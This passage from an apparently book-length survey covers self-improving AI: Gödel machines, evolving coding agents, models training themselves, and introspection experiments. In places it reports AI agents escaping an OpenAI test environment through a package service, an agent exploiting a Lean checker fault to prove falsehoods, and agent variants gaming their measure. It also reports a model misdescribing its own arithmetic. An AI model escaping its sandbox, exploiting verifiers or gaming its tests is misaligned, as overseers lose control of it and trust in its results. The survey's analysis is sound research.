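Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because a consistent theory can have false axioms, and a valid proof from them can lead the machine to make a harmful change. If we assume instead that the theory is sound, the theorem holds, but it adds little to the proof that the machine has already found. The important idea is in the target theorem, which requires the machine to count the value of further search before it rewrites itself.

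### What the machine knows and controls

The table places the Gödel machine on the earlier list of the senses of "complete".

| Sense | What the Gödel machine has |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of architecture | Axioms describing the hardware and the effect of every instruction |
| Self-description | The full text of its initial program, and the ability to read its current one |
| Knowledge of present state | Most of its memory, but not values that change as it reads them |
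| Self-prediction | Whatever it can prove about its future |
| Knowledge of soundness | No proof that its own theory is sound |
| Write access | All its software, but not the clock or the memory reserved for inputs |
| Full reach | Only the states it can get to by running its software and making rewrites it can prove useful |
| Effective choice | Only the changes for which it finds a proof |

The machine can learn about its present state by copying part of its memory into a proof as a theorem with a time attached. This does not work for the counter that shows which instruction is running, because reading the counter takes several instructions, which changes it. The machine can sometimes work out such a value by analysing its code.

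If "inner workings" means its program, the machine is close to autoscient. It also has almost complete write access, but it can use this access only when it has a proof, which is a much stricter condition than the general understanding Bostrom required.

### Whether useful changes have proofs

Programmers often adopt a faster method because it did well in tests, without proving that it will always help. Schmidhuber accepted that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long. He gave several reasons to think that enough provable improvements remain.

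The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the brief time it takes. Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because it concerns what programs do across infinitely many possible inputs, and a real machine encounters only a limited number of events while it runs.

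Small changes may be easier to justify than complete rewrites. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and settle the details later. The example uses a relaxed rule that accepts a change if the machine can prove it will make things no worse. The machine still needs axioms about shops, streets and hunger.

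Schmidhuber also argued that if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is his weakest reply, because people improve programs by trial and error all the time. His own group had done so with the success-story algorithm, which undid a learner's changes to itself unless reward came faster after them. A Gödel machine can also run experiments and use the results in its proofs, but it needs axioms that connect past results to future ones, and it still has to prove that the change is worth making.

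### When the axioms are wrong

Suppose the stamping arm overheats at full speed and breaks after 1,000 letters, but the axioms don't mention heat. The proof in the example is still valid, but the machine stamps 1,000 letters after the switch instead of 159,800. It would have stamped 40,000 if it hadn't rewritten itself. The rewrite also deleted the searcher, so the machine cannot look for a way to recover.

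Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by putting it into the axioms. The axioms can describe a set of possible environments, which lets the machine prove theorems about expected reward, and they can allow for unreliable hardware in the same way. This would help if the possibilities included an arm that overheats. It does not protect against a danger that the axioms mistakenly rule out.

The machine also depends on its designers to choose the right goal. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better, as measured by the present one, so it will not adopt a function that gives high scores for nothing. Like the present-goal agent in the physics example, it will protect its goal equally well if that goal is mistaken.

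### Whether the machine can trust its searcher

Schmidhuber held that one proof covers every later self-modification that a rewrite leads to, so the machine needs no separate method for checking changes to how it improves itself. But this makes the proof harder to find. If the new software includes a proof searcher, the machine must prove that the changes this searcher makes will be good. If the old and new searchers use the same theory, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle, as the lift agent did.

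Fallenstein and Soares (2014) raised this objection in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and found a further problem. Continuing to search also means relying on a proof searcher, and the machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the searcher could "prove" that any program is an improvement, and might happen to install the best one possible. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing to search would be better than the rewrite it is considering.

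They concluded that a Gödel machine could never prove any action strictly better than continuing. This is too broad. In the stamping example, the limit of 159,700 letters holds whatever the searcher later proves, because it depends only on the arm's speed and the time another proof would take. But this kind of argument works only when the rewrite comes close to the best any program could do, and most improvements do not.

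Fallenstein and Soares also described a partial remedy for a related design, using an infinite series of sound theories. Each theory can prove that the next is correct about claims that a computer could check one time step at a time, such as "the system never destroys the world". They could not extend this remedy to the Gödel machine. More recently, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* showed that Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee carries over to an "introspective self-improvement program". The guarantee has the same limits there.

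### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on a version that a computer could run. They described it in "A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations", a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). Their version represents the future as a continuation, a description of the instructions the machine is due to run next. The target theorem compares the continuation in which the machine waits until a given time and runs the switch program with the one in which it carries on as usual.

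They suggested two ways to find a proof. The machine can propose a rewrite and examine both continuations on a copy of itself until it determines which is better or runs out of time. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the form of a target theorem. In either case, the machine judges the result by its current utility function, not the altered copy's.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the computing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast would make up for this. That is true if a faster computer is available, but the argument does not cover what happens after a rewrite based on a false axiom. They also cautioned that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a poor program.

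By 2013, Steunebrink had built Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and change themselves while running. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), describes how Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered the technical problem of giving programs access to themselves solved.

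The reasoning was unfinished, as Steunebrink was still writing a description of how the system operates for the system itself to use, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also doubted that anyone could start such a machine and wait for it to become intelligent. He expected that people would need to spend a lot of time with their systems, testing and correcting them much as parents and schools do with children.

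### How far self-modification can go without new data

Even a machine that could prove the value of every change might run out of changes to make. Sebastian Benthall argued this in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's later work on superintelligence. Bostrom had modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential.

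Benthall pointed out that resistance may rise too. For example, if effort is 2*I* + 1 and resistance is *I* + 1, where *I* is intelligence, the growth rate is 1.5 when *I* is 1 and 1.99 when *I* is 100. It never reaches 2, so intelligence grows steadily but does not explode.

To find out whether resistance does rise, Benthall considered prediction, which almost every intelligent task requires. He modelled a predictor that starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

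- **Accuracy:** It can calculate the update more exactly, but cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed:** It can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** It has no intelligent way to improve its prior without data, because the prior represents whatever it believed before it had any.
- **Data:** It can keep improving with better data, but has to get them from the outside world.

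Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80 percent of the time, and three tosses give heads, heads and tails. The chance of this sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the biased coin. A perfect predictor therefore gives the fair coin a probability of 0.125 / 0.253, or about 49 percent. It cannot learn more from those tosses by rewriting its program, but another hundred tosses would probably show which coin it is.

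The limit is real, but it does not show how close any system is to it. A program that wastes most of its computing time may be able to improve greatly on the same hardware. A real system also cannot consider every hypothesis, so a rewrite that lets it represent new ones could improve its predictions from data it already has.

The model also leaves out tasks that depend more on calculation than on observation. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, and a mathematician can prove a theorem without learning anything new about the world. Even when a task needs data, a better program can choose more informative experiments, and a system with access to the internet or a laboratory can carry them out. Benthall accepted that access to data and hardware depends on the environment, and called the argument suggestive rather than decisive. His argument is a good reason to ask what data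 a self-modifying system can obtain, but not to dismiss the possibility of rapid improvement.

### Proof and self-modification in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use proof or statistical guarantees in narrower ways than Schmidhuber proposed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built an agent that rewrites the way it searches for mathematical proofs. A program called Lean checks each proof mechanically. The agent can change its instructions, tools and working methods, but not Lean or the software that calculates its score.

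After 15 generations of rewriting, the best agent solved 45.1 percent of 244 test problems, up from 12.7 percent for the original. Lean verified that the solutions were valid proofs, but not that any rewrite was an improvement. One ninth-generation agent solved only 11.9 percent, fewer than the original. Li and colleagues selected agents by their results, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps rewrites that test well.

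*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of each improvement with statistical evidence. The method limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, and divides this risk among all the changes the system might make. With a total limit of 5 percent, for example, the first change could have a risk of 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, halving each time. The tenth could have a risk of only about 1 in 20,000, so the system would need much stronger evidence to accept it.

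This addresses the way small risks add up over many changes, provided the tests are statistically valid. But the guarantee covers only the measure the designers chose. A system could improve on that measure at every step and still become worse at something nobody tested. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that stricter limits make the system miss more improvements and need more testing.

Proof can also establish that a program is safe, which is different from showing that a rewrite is useful. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that is true when the program starts, remains true after every step and rules out the accident in question. For a lift controller, the invariant might be "no door is open unless the lift is behind it". A self-modifying system could refuse any rewrite that lacked such a proof, even one that would improve its performance.

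Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, identified four things that such a proof depends on: the proof checker has to work correctly, the theory has to be consistent, the formal definition of safety has to mean what people intend, and the mathematical model has to match the real system. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment through a service for fetching software packages. The tests were designed as if the service could only fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. A proof based on the same assumption could have been valid without preventing the escape.

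Proof checkers can fail too. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed several faults in its core during 2026, after AI systems helped find them. An OpenAI agent had used one fault to prove a falsehood in two separate ways. In a Gödel machine, a fault like this could produce a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, including one that removed the proof checker.

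## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what tests better

A Gödel machine makes only changes it can prove are improvements, which rules out most changes to software built around a language model. For example, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help such a program, because the effect depends on how the model uses it. Several research groups have therefore dropped the proof requirement and let programs rewrite themselves by trial and error.

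Most of these programs are coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, lets it open and edit files, and controls the order of work. The model's parameters are hard to read, but the surrounding code is short and written in a normal programming language, so the agent can edit it like any other program.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

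Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent and built up an archive of its modified descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
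4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The selection program favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* children that can edit code, its weight is 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*). Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. For an invented archive of three agents, the chances are:

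| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely to be chosen as a parent, because it has already had four chances to produce a better one. Even the weakest agent has some chance of being chosen, so an idea that looks poor at first can still lead to a better agent.

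### What eighty rounds achieved

The main experiments ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems that users reported in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying language models stayed fixed, so all the gains came from the code around them, such as a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole thing, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

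Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a part removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, edits only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad edit handicaps every later version. Two ancestors of the winning agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The comparison with the versions that lacked an archive or self-improvement is not quite fair, though, since the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and those versions cost about $10,000 each.

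The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the sample but only 30.7 percent on the full set. A gap like this is common when a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. An agent that solves 30.7 percent of all tasks has about a one in six chance of solving at least 19 of 50 chosen at random. If ten such agents each took their own random sample, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 84 percent. The machine also used the same 50 tasks throughout, so its agents may have adapted to those tasks.

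The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, the original agent solved 35.6 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved agent 36.8 percent, so nearly all the benefit disappeared.

In a separate experiment on a different goal, some variants improved the measure instead of the behaviour it was meant to track.

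The system could predict little about what an edit would do. Only 51.3 percent of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, so almost half of the changes destroyed the ability that self-modification depends on. When the original agent made every edit, only 32.5 percent could. Self-modification had made the agents better at modifying themselves, but they were still far from reliable.

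### Judging an agent by its descendants

The aim of each round is to find agents that will produce better agents, and a high score on coding tasks is only a rough sign that an agent will do so. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that judges each agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 90, while agent B solves 3 of 10 and its descendants solve 42 of 90. A has the higher score of its own, but A's clade (A and its descendants) has 25 successes in 100 attempts and B's has 45, so the Huxley machine would usually choose B as the next parent.

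This brings back part of Schmidhuber's idea that a machine should consider the value of further search before it changes itself. Wang and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate this value from the descendants tested so far, and a new agent has no descendants.

The method found better agents than earlier methods while using less computing time. An agent developed with the small model GPT-5 mini matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on another set of tasks when run on the larger GPT-5. Later scores are higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7 percent for the Huxley machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3 percent for the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The two systems used different language models, so the scores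 do not show which search method is better.

### Editing the part that makes the edits

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that critics often fault these systems because people set the improvement procedure in advance and only the thing it improves can change. For instance, people wrote the Darwin machine's instructions for diagnosing a failure and designed them for coding.

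In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. Some meta agents gave themselves a memory and a record of past scores. One noted in its memory that the latest version was accepting 94 percent of the research papers it reviewed, and attributed this to an earlier correction that had gone too far.

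To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements, the experimenters froze some that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, then used them on a new task, producing programs that grade Olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders agreed with human experts on 63 percent of solutions. The original meta agent made no progress in as many rounds. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the evolved task agent.

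That is good evidence that skill at self-improvement can carry over between subjects. But the original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 63 points came from fixing the format. The head start also faded when all the agents kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Those with transferred experience reached 64 percent and those without it 61 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not think the results establish self-accelerating improvement.

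A hyperagent still cannot change its language model, its tasks, the test or the number of rounds. It also could not change the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, though it could in a preliminary one. According to the paper, "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware and objective.

### Letting the test change

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, moved part of the test inside the system. Their archive contains learned evaluators, such as a program that reviews code, as well as the agents they evaluate. All of them can change, but not at the same moment:

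1. For a fixed period, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, rival evaluators develop. The system scores them on a reference set with known answers, such as code changes that project maintainers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the reference set.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes grades from two different standards.

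The guarantee depends on how accurately the system measures the evaluators. If each measured score is within η of the true one, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one. For example, if scores are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement that looks like an improvement could be up to 4 points worse.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks that were not used in the search. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0 percent, and a standard agent solved 68.8 percent. All three used GPT-6 Astra with little time to reason. With more reasoning, the standard agent reached 83.0 percent and the resulting agent 85.7 percent, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.3 percentage points to 2.7.

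People chose the examples in the reference set, which stays fixed even though the evaluators can change. This restriction is sensible because a lenient evaluator could otherwise choose to be judged on examples that reward leniency.

### A model that writes its own training data

None of these systems changes its language model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to change themselves, using a method called SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A training program adjusts the model's parameters to fit those statements, and the adjusted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer training loop makes the model more likely to write the kinds of statements that led to the best answers.

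The effect of each step shows in the share of questions answered correctly:

| Training on each passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% |

This way, a small model learned to write slightly better study notes for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. In another experiment, a model chose training settings and ways to vary the examples for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which the experimenters had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

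SEAL changes the model's own parameters, which is a deeper change than the coding agents make, but the model has less control over it. The model has far too many parameters to read as text, so it never sees them. It can choose what to study but not which parameters change as a result. Each new lesson also slightly damages what it learned from earlier ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. In both studies, though, the model supplies only data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them.

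### What each system can change and foresee

| System | Can change | Cannot change | Basis for an edit before testing | Who sets the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and workflow | Language model, archive rules | Another model's diagnosis of a failed task | Experimenters |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | Language model, test | Scores of earlier agents and their descendants | Experimenters |
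| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that makes edits | Language model, test, usually parent selection | Past results and its own notes on them | Experimenters |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, evaluators and the part that makes edits | Language model, reference set, scoring software | Results on practice tasks | Learned evaluators, which must pass the experimenters' reference set |
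| SEAL | Its parameters, through training data and settings | Training procedure | Habits that earlier training rewarded | Experimenters |

ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), designs its next version by reasoning about its code, without running the candidates on any tasks. This is closer to how Bostrom's autopotent system would proceed, since it relies on understanding the architecture, but it loses the protection that tests provide when that understanding is wrong.

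Self-editing also has a theoretical limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats an agent's code and archive as its changeable state, and its language model, code repositories and test feedback as outside resources. If those resources stay fixed, one unchanging program could imitate the whole history of edits by running each version in turn. An agent therefore cannot, by rewriting itself, solve a problem that no unchanging program with the same resources could solve. It may still find solutions much faster than its original version would have.

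### AI work on successor models

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the job into engineering, including writing code and overseeing training, and research. By May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Before February 2025, the share was a few percent. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

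Lines of code are easier to count than research decisions, but one decision about which experiment to run may matter more than a thousand lines of routine software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 test of research ability in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem that people had given them. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Claude also checks every proposed change to the codebase. A review of past incidents showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. As of mid-2026, Anthropic held that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

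Even being able to do so would not give a system power over itself. When Claude writes code for a training run, the run produces a new set of parameters, but the Claude that wrote the code keeps its old parameters and goes on answering users as before.

Claude also has little control over what the successor will be like through this work. People decide whether to start the training run and whether to release the result. Someone can also write every line of a training program without knowing what parameters it will produce, just as SEAL's model writes a lesson without information about which of its parameters the lesson will change.

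The difference between rewriting itself and creating a successor may matter less to an agent with goals in the outside world. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent could use its present goals to judge a successor, just as it uses them to judge a rewrite. If it could shape the successor's goals, it would lose nothing by its own standard when the successor took over.

### What makes the later system the same one

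A system that could rewrite its own tests and its description of itself might not be able to recognise a later version as itself, because it would use those tests and that description to do so. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that any modification needs something that stays fixed while the rest changes. People provide this for ordinary software through version records and controlled releases, while the continuity of the body provides it for a human being.

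Perrier represents a system by three operations. *U* updates the system, *D* is the set of tests it uses to tell its own features apart, and *R* produces its description of itself. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. A system has unconditional identity if some property that picks it out commutes with all three. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it holds only relative to what an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

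Suppose a lift controller answers calls in 0.8 seconds and describes itself as "fast" because its limit for "fast" is one second. An update then cuts the limit to half a second and changes nothing else. If the controller describes itself first and carries the description through the update, the description is still "fast", but if it updates first and then describes itself, the description is "slow". Perrier's main theorem generalises this. When an update changes the tests a system uses to build its description, *UR* and *RU* will differ unless the differences happen to cancel out.

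The theorem shows that a self-description can go out of date, but a controller with a stricter definition of "fast" is still much the same controller. Perrier's mathematics also allows a property to survive every update if the property meets an extra condition. The result is best taken as a warning against using a system's own report as proof that it is still the same system.

Perrier classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine inconsistently, in one passage as a system with a fixed point outside its self-modification, because its benchmark never changes, and in another as a system that alters its own tests. The first description is right, since the machine's agents cannot edit the benchmark or the rules of the archive.

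The archive also raises the problem of branching, which Perrier mentions. Suppose agent 12 produces agents 30 and 31 and remains in the archive. If each child were literally the same agent as its parent, the two children would be the same agent as each other, yet they run different code and may solve different tasks. Descent alone therefore doesn't make a child the same agent as its parent.

A rule based on similarity can miss gradual change. If a new version counts as the same system when it gives the same answers as the previous version to at least 95 of 100 questions, every step in a series could pass, and after 20 steps the system might share no answers with the original. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this, but only while the system could not edit the record of the original's answers or lower the pass mark.

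Nothing inside a system that rewrites itself settles whether the later version is still the same system. The answer depends on which standard someone applies. For a designer, the useful standard is usually a practical one, such as whether the later version keeps the same goals or still honours a commitment. If a system replaced its goals, memories and tests all at once, it would be hard to say whether it had modified itself or built a successor and switched itself off.

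### How far these agents are from autopotence

The coding agents partly meet Bostrom's standard of general self-understanding. They can read all of their own code and often explain what each piece does, but they cannot inspect the language model that does nearly all the thinking. They also cannot change the model, so their power over themselves is limited to the code around it.

The agents also choose changes more by trial runs, like the payroll clerk, than by expertise, like a neuroscientist. This works because the archive keeps every usable version where the agents can't alter it, so a broken new version does no lasting harm.

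Experimenters deliberately withhold some of the power these agents lack. The rules that select parents and the software that scores them are ordinary code that a coding agent could rewrite, but experimenters mostly do not allow this because control over the test would encourage wireheading.

The lack of knowledge is harder to fix, because even an agent allowed to overwrite its model's parameters would have very little idea which of the billions to change.

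## A language model asked what is happening inside it

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion parameters, stored as numbers in a file. Reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years. The numbers have no labels, because a training program set them through many small adjustments and nobody recorded what any of them is for. An agent with the file would be in the same position as the payroll clerk.

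Yet a model can describe itself fluently when asked. It learned from human writing, including people's accounts of how they solve problems and articles about how language models work. It can produce a plausible account of its own workings from this material alone, without examining those workings.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model used several paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

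When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign of this method in the model's calculation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

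A model might know its dispositions, such as that it would answer "95" to this question; its present state, such as that it is now representing a sum that ends in 5; or its mechanism, meaning how such states combine to produce the answer. Claude gave the correct sum but described the mechanism incorrectly. These three kinds of knowledge roughly match self-prediction, knowledge of present state and knowledge of architecture in the earlier list of senses of "complete".

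### When a self-report counts as introspection

Here, a language model introspects when its report about its internal state depends causally on that state. A report can be accurate without depending on what it describes. For example, a thermometer with its needle stuck at 20 degrees is accurate in a 20-degree room, but its reading does not depend on the room's temperature. To find out whether a thermometer works, one has to change the temperature and see whether the needle moves.

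Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, set out a stricter definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). It requires the model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register something about the state before putting it into words. A model that says "love" only because someone has stimulated the corresponding part of it does not meet this last condition.

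The condition about written text excludes some impressive results. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts later tests in which the model's answer followed the style of its sentence, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. When researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

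### Predicting one's own answers

If a model has inside knowledge of its dispositions, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024), on models that are now several generations old. They asked a model questions such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a particular list of animals. In a separate conversation, they gave it the list and checked the prediction. The model had to predict the letter immediately, so it could not write down the animal first.

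Untrained models were poor at this. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, was right 32.6 percent of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a rival on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested both on types of task that they had left out of the training:

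| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Correct when it predicted itself | Correct when the rival predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The other model had the same kind of evidence, so patterns in the examples do not easily explain the gap. Greater ability does not explain it either, because each model was better than the other at predicting its own behavior. More data did not help much, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

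The trained models' predictions also roughly matched how likely they were to give different answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. A perfect self-predictor would give "a" a 70 percent chance of being the second letter. The models' predictions followed these probabilities more closely than a rival's did, even though training had shown the models only their most likely answer to each question.

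In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, with no hypothetical questions in the training. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. If the predictions had come from memorised facts about itself, they would have continued to match the old behaviour.

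Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out the animal internally and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why models failed to predict the length of their answers or the main character of a story they would write, since a model cannot compose a whole story while calculating one word. A program that predicts itself by running a full copy has a similar problem. Llama also had no advantage in predicting itself on the question of whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. It predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

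### The near-twin test

A model resembles itself more closely than any other model does, and that alone might give it an advantage. A tester needs a nearly identical model to separate the effect of this resemblance from that of inside access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

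The researchers tested each model's knowledge of grammar with pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and also asked it which was better English. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

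The models did not show this. Their answers were mostly correct, but each model's answers matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Song and colleagues found the same when they asked models to choose the next word of a text. Some of these texts were nonsense, so there was no right answer that could lead all the models to the same choice.

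This weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion but does not overturn it, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and nearly identical models agree so often that any advantage from inside access would be hard to detect. Song and colleagues also acknowledged that larger, closed models might do better. The safest reading is that models do not automatically consult their own probabilities when asked about grammar, although training can give them some ability to predict their own short answers.

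Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Lindsey mentions an experiment in which a model trained to make risky choices described itself as risk-seeking. In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of each option, much as someone choosing a flat might care twice as much about light as about price. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such reports may come from stored knowledge about the habit rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

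### Putting a concept into the model

Testing knowledge of a present state requires a state that the experimenter knows and the model cannot work out from the conversation. Lindsey created one by altering a model's activations, the values it computes while reading and writing. A model computes these in a series of layers, each working on the results of the layer before. The experiment went as follows:

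1. Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. What remained was a pattern that represents bread.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials.
3. He added the bread pattern to the activations at one layer and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning bread, and then identified it correctly.

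Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. The injections were at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and at a well-chosen strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Guessing is therefore a poor explanation. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate is probably below 3 percent. A model that said "yes" at random 3 percent of the time would say it at least 10 times in 50 only about once in 500,000 attempts. Lindsey also tested less obvious explanations:

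| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
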